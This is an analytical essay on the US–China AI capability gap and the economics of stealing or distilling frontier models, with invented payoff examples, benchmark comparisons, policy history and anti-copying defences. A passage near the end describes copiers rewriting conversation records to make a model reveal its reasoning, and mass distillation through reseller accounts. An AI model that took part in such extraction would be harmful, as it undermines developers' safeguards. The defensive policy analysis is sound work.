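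K3 also came third on a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. scaling01 calculated that this put it only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. But 58% of the index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, so scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests on Moonshot's own list, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. That list was narrow, though, with 24 tests on vision or agent tasks and none on hacking or biology.

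The British and American governments tested K3's hacking ability together. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on a test of turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never reached the most serious result, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Mythos Preview had scored 57% on the same test in CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier, but GLM-5.2's score differed slightly between the two reports, so the numbers are not exactly comparable.

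The institutes also tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

K3 had therefore nearly caught up at building web pages and much everyday programming, but not at hacking, which matters more to a state. It was also weak at advanced mathematics. In Epoch AI's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model then seven months old.

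### What distorts the estimates

Public tests overstate the ability of models whose developers prepare for them. A company can train its model on similar questions or keep adjusting it until the score goes up. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, so an index built on public tests probably understates the gap between them.

Unreleased models also distort estimates of the gap. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, so any estimate that counts from public release starts too late. American companies also spend longer on safety testing, which scaling01 guesses could add another month. But China has unreleased models as well. The Cipher Brief quotes Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec, who thinks the real gap may be smaller than it appears because outsiders can't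 see what these models can do.

An overall American lead of five months may include fields where China is ahead and others where it is a year behind. Gul argues that there may never be a single Chinese company that beats the American leaders at everything, and that different companies may take the lead in different fields. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already makes one of the most capable video generators.

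The date of the measurement can matter more than any of this. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model on Epoch AI's index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and American companies had passed its level 7.1 months earlier. The next day Moonshot released K3, and the gap fell to 4.4 months. By 1 September it had grown to 5.9 months, because no Chinese company had released anything better. Someone can therefore make China appear to be catching up or falling behind by choosing to measure on the day of a Chinese release or the day before.

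Test scores also don't measure the computing resources needed to run a model. K3 is very large, and scaling01 says it needs more computation than American models to reason to an answer. The same number of chips could therefore do less work with K3 than with an American model.

### Whether the lead has been shrinking

The table uses Epoch AI's September scores for seven Chinese models, each of which set a Chinese record when it came out. The shorter time starts with the first American model that scored at least as high, and the longer time starts with the last American record that the Chinese model beat. Both end on the day the Chinese model was released, when the gap is smallest.

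| Chinese model | Released | Months behind | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | about 14 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 to 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 6.7 to 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.7 to 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 5.2 to 6.0 | 8.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 | 5.2 |

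The lead shrank sharply between May 2024 and January 2025, grew during 2025, and shrank again in the first half of 2026. K3 was no closer to the frontier than R1 had been, so on this measure the lead has not shrunk lastingly since early 2025. Between January and May 2026, the gap in months shrank but the gap in points grew, because American companies were improving quickly.

Other measures show China closing in. Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, publishes the gap as a percentage of the score. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that the gap averaged 10 to 15% over the year before this summer, and fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. It dropped to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily. The same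 article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who thinks China is two or three months behind.

A shrinking percentage gap between test scores is weak evidence that Chinese models are catching up. As both countries' models approach full marks, the gap has to shrink, even if one country's models are still much better at hard tasks. This is why GPT-5.5 and V4 were nearly level in mathematics. The Bloomberg figures do show that Chinese models are now good enough for more of the tasks tested, which matters to customers.

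The forecasts disagree in the same way. In July, scaling01 found that if trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but would not catch up on Epoch AI's. CAISI's results can support either conclusion. The Decoder, a technology news site, took the agency's chart of V4 to show a widening gap, but in the agency's assessment of GLM-5.2 two months later, the gap was shorter.

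The size of the gap in December 2026 is less certain, because both countries have released new models since Epoch AI compiled its September scores, including DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. The only direct evidence on the newest American models is the British institute's December test, in which both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated network. K3 had beaten a much easier network only once in ten attempts, so the American lead in hacking may well have grown.

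In late November Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, expected the overall lead to grow from between three and six months to nine, which was also Ahmed's upper figure. Both were forecasting the effect of new American restrictions. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot said its usual six months between major releases could become 12 or more if it lost all access to computing abroad. The lead in December is likely to be five to nine months, with the upper end depending on whether Chinese companies have released anything much better than K3.

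### Why the lead is short

One explanation for the short lead is that far fewer technology experts are moving to the United States than before, a Stanford finding reported in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). Another is that following is easier than leading, because followers can see which ideas work from the leader's published research and products. Competition among China's many developers may also help it catch up, and the failure of one or two would hardly slow the rest.

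Axios points to the smuggling of restricted Nvidia chips into China, and Parekh adds that Chinese companies rent chips in data centres just outside the country. Both also mention distillation, which saves compute but is probably not the main cause. Not every model needs chips from abroad, however. According to Gul, the food-delivery company Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips, and within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there depends on price as well as quality, so this doesn't show that LongCat was close to the frontier.

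None of the measurements can separate these causes. Better engineers, more smuggled chips or more of Claude's answers could each narrow the gap in scores by the same amount. Timing helps only a little. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found that Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, and considered whether distillation was the reason. But the same pattern could come from companies training for the skills the index tests, a few lucky bets, or following being easier than leading.

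Parekh notes that the American restrictions of November 2026 hit smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation in the same month, so they won't settle the matter either.

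## What a shorter lead does to the incentives

Halving the lead can turn a profitable theft into a losing one. In the invented example used earlier, a follower eight months behind gained $160 million on average from trying to steal a technology. If the follower is only four months behind and nothing else changes, a successful theft brings the technology forward by two months instead of six. In millions of dollars, the average gain is now

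**0.3 × (200 × 2 + 500) − 350 = −80**

where 350 is the cost of the operation plus the average penalty. The theft breaks even at a lead of about 5.3 months.

The loss could be larger, because a follower four months from finishing has probably already spent part of its $1,000 million development budget. If it has spent half, the theft can save only half of the rest, and the average loss grows to $155 million. But a follower that close probably has good engineers. If they need one month instead of two to steal and absorb the technology, the original loss shrinks to $20 million.

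The 5.3 months comes from invented numbers, so it isn't comparable to the real American lead. But whatever the real lead is, shortening it reduces the benefit to a thief who steals to gain time.

### When each month is worth more

A month's head start is worth more when AI improves faster, but that conclusion assumes its value is constant. According to scaling01, the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks twice as long. If the doubling took eight months, the same lead would mean tasks only 1.4 times as long.

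AI now seems to be speeding up its own development. Staff of the independent evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and studying internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

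If the value of a month rises in proportion to the pace of progress, METR's estimates have these effects on a theft at a four-month lead:

| Pace of progress | Value of a month | Average gain from theft |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | $200 million | −$80 million |
| 1.4 times as fast | $280 million | −$32 million |
| 1.5 times | $300 million | −$20 million |
| 1.9 times | $380 million | $28 million |
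| 2 times | $400 million | $40 million |
| 2.8 times | $560 million | $136 million |

METR's estimate was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says one possible explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. In this example, theft becomes worthwhile once progress is about 1.7 times as fast, and METR's estimates lie on both sides of that figure. The value of a month also depends on the thief. An agency that looks for flaws in software may gain a lot from a faster-moving frontier, while one that translates intercepted messages may gain little.

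METR's finding about compute also affects the incentive to steal. A thief can copy methods but not chips, so if Anthropic's progress sped up without faster growth in training compute, more of its advantage probably lies in things a thief could take.

Anthropic seems to agree, since it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was holding the research back. This suggests the company believes its secrets are valuable to competitors, though it was also about to sell shares and had an interest in seeming to have valuable secrets. Without the removed evidence, outsiders can't check METR's conclusion.

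### Stealing a researcher

A model that speeds up AI research may itself be the best thing to steal. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much work such a model does. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Her reasoning starts from the fact that a model's ability depends on both the compute used to train it and the efficiency of the training methods. If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, the methods must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to

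**√(labour × experimental compute)**

To make discovery two to three times as fast with the same compute, labour has to increase by the square of the speedup, or four to nine times. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of a thief's gain. If a stolen model multiplied the thief's research labour by ten, the thief would find better methods √10, or about 3.2, times as fast. If running the model took half of the chips the thief uses for experiments, the speed-up would fall to √5, or about 2.2. A thief with few chips could also run fewer copies of the model, so its labour might increase much less than tenfold. Even so, doubling the pace of research would be worth far more than a few months' use of a better chatbot.

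But a follower can get some of this help without stealing. Anthropic says that Chinese developers already use American models to speed up their own research, which takes only an account. The reason to steal is therefore the gap between the best model on sale and the best one inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear when the unreleased models are included.

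### Stolen models age faster

Faster progress also makes a stolen model obsolete sooner. If the owner's research doubles in speed, a stolen copy falls as far behind in three months as it previously would have in six, so a thief that wants to stay near the frontier has to steal twice as often.

A shorter lead favours lasting access over a single break-in. With a four-month lead and the original value of a month, one successful theft is worth $900 million, but an attempt loses $80 million on average. If a hidden program or a recruited employee could deliver three models in a row for the same cost and with the same 30% chance of success, the average gain would be $460 million. Staying longer makes discovery more likely, but even if the chance of being caught rose from 50% to 90%, the average gain would be $220 million.

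A shorter lead and faster progress may therefore change how states steal AI more than how much they steal. A spy service has less reason to steal a model already on sale, because others will soon match it, and more reason to place someone where the next models are being trained.

### Theft that saves no time at all

Some copying pays even if it doesn't bring the follower's model forward by a day. Suppose a Chinese developer will finish its next model in four months whether or not it copies anything, but distilled answers would save it $200 million in compute and expert-written data. The method works 90% of the time, and the cost and average penalty together come to $30 million. The gain is

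**0.9 × 200 − 30 = 150**

or $150 million, almost as much as the original theft gained at an eight-month lead. The length of the lead has dropped out of the calculation. As long as the leader's model is better than the follower's in some useful way, there is something to copy.

A shorter lead should therefore discourage expensive, risky theft meant to save time, but do little to discourage cheap copying meant to save money. American companies complain most about the cheap copying, although they can detect it much more easily than a successful spy.

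### What the inventor earns

A shorter lead hurts the leader more directly. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month above its running costs until a follower matches it, after which competition removes those earnings. The developer breaks even with a six-month lead. It makes $1 billion if the lead is eight months and loses $1 billion if the lead is four.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the lead is shorter. A competitor that catches up through its own research takes away the same four months of profit as one that steals.

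Francis (2026), the head of an American AI company that serves police forces, applies this reasoning to China in Palladium magazine. Research and training can account for more than half of a leading developer's compute costs. A company that skips both and only runs an open-weight model can charge less and still make money. If enough customers switch to such companies, Francis argues, American developers will lose their reason to invest, and the American military will go without the technology that investment would have produced.

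However, profits rarely disappear on the day a competitor catches up. If customers in the example were slow to switch and the model earned $150 million a month for another ten months, the developer with a four-month lead would make $500 million in profit. Market growth helps even more. If the market doubled, so that the model earned $1,000 million a month, a four-month lead would be as profitable as an eight-month lead was before.

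American developers also compete with each other. By scaling01's count, Anthropic launched Fable 5 30 days before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 followed a week later. If customers see the American models as close substitutes, Anthropic's most profitable period ended when OpenAI's model came out, and a longer lead over China would not have extended it much.

### Prices and investment in 2026

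The predicted fall in investment has not happened so far. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 it covers. Todd also thinks "fierce competition from open source" keeps prices below what the models are worth to customers, so competition has probably cost the developers money without stopping their growth.

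Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. It took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and had committed to about $800 billion of compute. A company would be unlikely to sign contracts of that size if it expected copies to destroy its profits.

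Growth slowed in the third quarter, but Anthropic rented many chips at short notice, which suggests that it had more demand than it had planned for. Long contracts could also hide a later problem, because Anthropic will still have to pay for much of the compute it has ordered even if competition reduces prices. Its spending may therefore keep rising for some time after the reason for it has weakened.

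Chinese models also do not stay cheap as they get better. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* reports that Moonshot charged about $12 per million tokens for K3, close to the price of Anthropic's mid-tier models and far above the heavily discounted prices of Moonshot's earlier releases. A large model is expensive to run even if some of its training data was cheap. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Axios that American developers would not lobby against open-weight models unless they still saw a serious threat. That is plausible, but companies also lobby against threats that are only possible.

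This evidence suggests that the market has grown faster than the lead has shrunk. The inventor's problem would get worse if growth slowed while the followers stayed close.

### How a leader can respond

A leader that expects followers to catch up quickly can hide more, release later or move faster.

Hiding methods and a model's reasoning slows followers who learn from the product, but it also prevents other American researchers from building on those methods and outside evaluators from checking claims about them.

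Whether a delayed release protects the lead depends on how the follower catches up. Suppose the leader keeps a model to itself for two months. If the follower is developing a comparable model through its own research, it will finish on the same day as it would have without the delay, and the leader will have lost two months of sales. If the follower relies on distillation, which means querying the model to copy it, it can't start until the release. The leader then keeps its full period of sales but receives the money later. Delay is therefore a better defence against distillation than against an independent competitor, but it also gives spies more time to steal the model before it goes on sale.

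A developer can also sell a weaker version of its best model. Francis describes Anthropic's Fable as a version of Mythos with reduced capabilities, and says government and selected cybersecurity customers get the full model. He expects the gap between public and restricted models to widen, and thinks the American government should then help pay for models whose sale it prevents. This arrangement would keep the strongest capabilities away from distillers, but it would also make developers depend on the state for part of their income and leave ordinary businesses with models that fall further behind the best.

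The remaining choice is to replace each model before followers match it. A developer with a four-month lead can stay ahead by releasing a better model every four months, but at $3,000 million each, these models would lose money. If AI did enough of the research to halve that cost, each model would make a profit of $500 million. This may be partly why Anthropic, in Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, says it will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to improve AI. On that view, faster research protects a developer's business from followers, and it also produces the models most worth stealing.

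### Why a follower needs someone to follow

Copying can hurt the follower if cheap copies drive the leader out of business. Suppose distillation saves the follower $150 million on each new model, or $1.5 billion over ten models. If that happened after three models, the follower would have saved only $450 million and would have to find the next ideas itself.

Without a leader, a follower would also have to pay for the failed experiments, and it would have trouble doing so. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) combined.

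If there were only one follower, and it was far-sighted, it might therefore hold back, as a fishing fleet might leave enough fish to breed. But China has dozens of developers. One that stopped distilling would give up its $150 million and hardly help the American companies, because its competitors would continue. Only the Chinese government could restrain all of them, and it might not want to.

Francis points out that a government could aim for the leader's collapse. If China acted as one rational planner, he writes, giving away distilled models could be a clever way to cripple an American industry with great military importance. But Chinese developers also publish their weights to win users and a reputation, so the pattern would look much the same without any plan. A government that followed such a plan would be betting that its own companies could keep inventing once they had nobody to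 copy.

### When the follower has its own secrets

As a follower gets better, it acquires technology that others might want. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft covered 40 technologies in total, and the rest were in solar power and biotechnology. Public comments closed on 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day the draft came out.

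The draft would ban exports of models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and of powerful AI agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. Other advanced models would face restrictions. According to Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, a model counts as advanced if it took at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks among the world's ten best.

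The controls cover selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, letting a foreign company take control of its owner, and installing an unpublished model on foreign computers. They don't apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through an app or website, or to anything already published. K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion weights, but their published versions are exempt. ERNIE 5.0 is also above the limit and would not be exempt, because its developer keeps its weights secret.

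The Chinese government recently blocked the sale of an AI company to an American buyer, treating the loss of the technology as a security matter even though nobody had stolen it. The start-up Manus developed an AI agent in China, then moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026, according to Rong, and Manus abandoned the deal in August.

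Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives the reasoning of Chinese analysts, who say the country used to rely on imported technology and now also exports it. Cui Fan, a trade professor, wanted to keep China's best technologies from being "cherry-picked" by other countries. The commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was aimed at no particular country and was partly meant to prevent misuse, for example of systems that write malicious software.

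Export licensing doesn't stop spies, just as Britain's ban on exporting textile machines didn't stop Samuel Slater from memorising their designs. But a country with secrets to lose has a new reason not to steal, because the victim's country could steal from it in return. Suppose that in the original example, with its eight-month lead, the theft created a 40% chance that the victim's country would retaliate by taking Chinese secrets worth $400 million. The expected loss would be $160 million, which would cancel the whole gain from the theft. The threat is weaker in practice because the United States says it does not steal secrets for its companies, and Chinese officials may believe that the United States would take military secrets regardless of what China does.

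The draft could also make theft more attractive to other countries. A country that can wait for a free model has little reason to steal one, and the exemption for published technology still allows free releases for now. But Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese authorities had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possibly restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If the best Chinese models stopped being free, a country without a leading developer would have to buy access, fall behind or steal.

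### Theft and the pace of the race

A lead gives a developer time for caution. Suppose a company is eight months ahead and spends three months testing a dangerous model before using it. It will still be first by five months. But if a thief copies the model on the day it is finished and needs two months to put it to use, the thief will be first by a month, since it has no reason to run the tests. A leader that insists on being first then has to keep its testing under two months. Even the possibility of a theft is enough to make such a leader shorten its tests.

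Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument. It says that when Chinese models are close behind, companies in both countries feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It wants policies that would give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it calls "critical breathing room". Anthropic gives an example of this fear in its own share filing, where it warns that stricter rules in Western countries could let competitors elsewhere innovate and grow faster, as reported in *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

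American developers have sometimes used their lead to be cautious. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders before anyone else, and the American government temporarily restricted Fable for fear that it could be used as a cyber weapon. Francis considers K3 a stunning blow to that policy, because Moonshot released a model of roughly similar power about a week after Fable returned to the market. But British and American testers found K3 well behind the best American models at hacking, the ability that had caused the concern, so the lead was still long enough for the precaution to be useful.

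But a company can also use a secure lead to go faster. American developers have had a lead of several months since 2023 and have not used it to slow down. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace. Mowshowitz interprets the company's filing to mean that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's closest competitors are American, so better protection against Chinese theft would not make a competitor such as OpenAI slow down.

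Fear of theft can even be a reason not to hurry. If a thief always steals the leader's newest model two months after it is finished, working faster doesn't lengthen the lead, and the thief gets the next model sooner too. A leader worried mainly about what the thief will do with the model might do better to secure it before finishing it.

The follower's fears also affect how much it will risk. Francis thinks that the first country whose AI can improve itself without human researchers may gain a permanent advantage. A Chinese official who believed this would see a secure American lead of two years as an emergency, and might accept almost any penalty to steal the model or sabotage it. Not everyone in China seems to believe this. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower* quotes an observer there who found "quiet confidence" that the country would not fall far behind, even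 if it never fully caught up. That is one person's impression, but a follower that doesn't expect the leader's advantage to become permanent has less reason to take desperate risks.

Security against theft therefore makes caution possible without making it likely. A leader can't gain much time by holding back models that leak within weeks. Even if its models are secure, it can gain time only if its domestic competitors also wait or it is willing to lose customers to them.

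## Ways to make stealing pay less

Companies and governments can discourage theft by making it fail more often, punishing the thief, or making the stolen technology less useful. In the earlier hypothetical example, a theft with a 30% chance of success gained $160 million on average. The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held constant, to eliminate that gain.

| What changes | Starting value | Gain disappears at | Measures that could do it |
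|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 30% | about 21% | Company security, account checks |
| Worth of a successful theft | $1,700 million | about $1,170 million | Altered answers, limits on chips |
| Chance of punishment | 50% | about 77% | Better investigation, shared evidence |
| Size of the penalty | $600 million | $920 million | Prosecution, sanctions |

Defences also work against a thief nobody has identified. A penalty needs a culprit, and usually one the victim's government can reach.

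### Prosecuting the thieves

Under the Economic Espionage Act, theft of trade secrets carries up to 10 years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years and a fine of up to $5 million, but prosecutors have to show that the defendant meant to benefit a foreign state or knew the theft would do so. This is hard to prove when the recipient is a private Chinese start-up that hopes for state money, as many do. The judge in Linwei Ding's case threw out his economic espionage convictions for this reason.

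The case is easier when the defendant works for the state. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation. American investigators lured him to Belgium, where police arrested him in 2018, and a jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021. He received 20 years in prison. Few intelligence officers travel to places where they can be arrested, though. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

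Prosecution therefore mostly threatens people who live in the United States. That is still useful, because a foreign intelligence service that wants an insider has to find someone willing to risk prison. But Ding's sentence, one day less than a year, is a weak deterrent to an engineer who expects to become rich.

### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. It soon spread to university researchers who had failed to declare Chinese posts or funding on official forms, which is a different offence from stealing secrets. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by December 2021. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, while 23 concerned researchers' disclosures. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Courts had convicted only about a quarter of the defendants, partly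 because many of the others were in China.

Several of the university cases failed. Agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had not found that prosecutors acted out of bias. But he said the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

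In a survey published in the journal PNAS in 2023, 72% of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

Such fear can make theft more useful to a follower, which needs skilled people to use what it steals. A programme that drives experienced researchers to China helps to supply them. Nobody has shown that the initiative deterred enough theft to make up for this, and it would be hard to show because deterred thefts leave no record.

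### The 2015 agreement

When Obama and Xi agreed in September 2015 not to hack companies for commercial gain, the United States had just made the threat of punishment more credible. In April Obama had signed an order allowing sanctions on foreigners who profited from hacking, and by late summer officials were preparing to use it on Chinese companies.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by the 72 groups it linked to China had dropped by about 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, possibly because of the indictments in May 2014. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on corruption, which would have made it riskier for military hackers to steal for private clients on the side. Some of the hacking also moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were harder to detect,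 so part of the reported drop may reflect intrusions that FireEye missed.

The steepest drop came in the summer before the agreement, when sanctions seemed likely. That fits the view that pressure worked, at least for a while. By November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the NSA, had said publicly that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The two governments were in a trade war by then, so China had less to lose from another dispute.

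I would guess from this that the agreement strengthened a decline that had other causes and then lapsed with the relationship that supported it.

### The memorandum and the bill

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation but created no new penalty. The memorandum went to the heads of federal departments, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, reports that the administration committed to warning companies about the copiers' methods, developing good defensive practice and exploring ways to hold the copiers accountable. The administration didn't name the legal powers it would use or mention the link between distillation and chips.

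The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 43–0 that week goes further. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) would have the government identify foreign companies that extract the capabilities of closed American models, along with the resellers who supply them with accounts. The government would publish the copiers' names, and officials would then vote on whether to add offenders to the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying them without a licence. The president could also freeze their American assets.

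Under the bill, the copying is an offence if it breaches terms that specifically forbid training other models on the provider's answers, even if the copier used no false names or hacked accounts. The companies would therefore in effect write part of the rule. Officials could infer a copier's purpose from the volume and pattern of its queries, or from their timing relative to the release of its own model. The bill covers any foreigner who carries out such an extraction, which could include a French start-up. The government could not publish a victim's confidential information without permission, so a company might be put on the public list because of evidence it had never seen.

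The case for using the Entity List is that adding a company to it takes much less proof than a trial. Just Security says officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company threatens national security or foreign policy. It proposes listing offenders first, then barring American cloud companies from supplying them, and freezing their assets only if the distillation continues.

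But Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025 for allegedly helping the Chinese military, and its models have stayed within about half a year of the frontier. Listed companies can rent chips abroad or set up new subsidiaries, sometimes within weeks.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says its penalties would make these attacks "cost more than they yield". In the earlier invented example, distillation gained $200 million on average, after allowing for a 50% chance of a $100 million penalty. To cancel that gain, the penalty would have to be $500 million, or $2.5 billion if the chance of punishment were only 10%. In its cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects that "very few additional people and entities" would be affected. A few large penalties could still deter the main copiers,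 because the government's own list of suspects has only about six names.

None of this has happened yet. Zhou (2026) found in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, Washington had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to add such developers to the list and Congress to pass the bill. The October sanctions on Ding's company and its investors were for an insider's theft from Google, not distillation. A newer House bill, which Johnson describes, would only have the standards agency NIST define a distillation attack and then write voluntary guidance.

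### Making a model harder to copy

Providers can act without waiting for Congress. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI told them to look for accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, or that reach maximum use as soon as they open. Someone copying a model wants as many answers as possible before the provider notices, while a normal customer usually starts slowly and has quiet hours.

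Blocking accounts one at a time doesn't achieve much. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and that one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, mixing the copiers' questions with ordinary traffic. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot in February and more than 23 million in September. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but if Anthropic's attribution is right, public exposure had not stopped the company.

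The agencies also suggested subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive. The copier then pays for bad training data and may not find out until its model performs poorly. This should be least effective where answers are easy to check. For example, a copier can run a program and discard it if it fails, and the copiers seem most interested in programming. The agencies say Chinese companies already test the quality of answers to detect this kind of defence.

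Zhou reports that in October Anthropic restricted its customers' ability to edit the record of a conversation. Software that uses a model normally sends the earlier conversation back with each new request, so someone trying to copy a model could rewrite that record to trick the model into revealing its reasoning.

Copiers also spread their queries over several providers, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. Sharing warnings would help, but Toner told the Senate that the companies' lawyers advise them to limit such cooperation for fear of breaking competition law. She wants the Justice Department to say plainly that joint defence is legal. The companies have relied on a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information. Legis1 notes that Congress had extended that law only until 30 September 2026.

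### Protecting the weights

Altering a model's answers does not stop someone from stealing the file itself. Preventing that theft requires the expensive security measures that RAND set out, some of which depend on the government. Toner points out that companies need classified intelligence about who is trying to rob them, and that slow security clearances can keep their staff from seeing it. State employment laws may also discourage the close vetting and monitoring of employees needed for a serious defence against insiders. Toner asks for "a scalpel", meaning careful limits on who can reach the most sensitive secrets, because a general crackdown on foreign staff would drive away people the industry depends on.

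These measures slow research too. If only 20 people may see a training method, other researchers can't improve it or notice its flaws. A developer that expects its lead to last only four months may decide that slower research would harm it more than an occasional leak.

### Limiting the thief's chips

Since 19 November 2026, American chip rules have been stricter for foreign data centres, where Chinese developers rent chips they can't import. A supplier now needs a licence to send American chips to one that gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100s (KIberblick, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, 2026).

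If each copy of a stolen model needs 16 chips, as assumed earlier, 750 H100s could run 46 copies. That might be enough for some hacking but not for a commercial service. If the limit applies to each data centre separately, as KIberblick's description suggests, a thief could run more copies by renting chips in several data centres. Training a large model across many distant sites is much harder, so the rule should do more to stop a Chinese company from building a model than to stop a spy agency from using a stolen one.

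Chip limits can also make distillation more attractive. Suppose they double the cost of the follower's own development, from $1 billion to $2 billion. If distillation still saves 10% of that cost, the average gain from it rises from $200 million to $290 million. A copier can buy answers from an American model with a credit card, and the model runs on the American company's chips.

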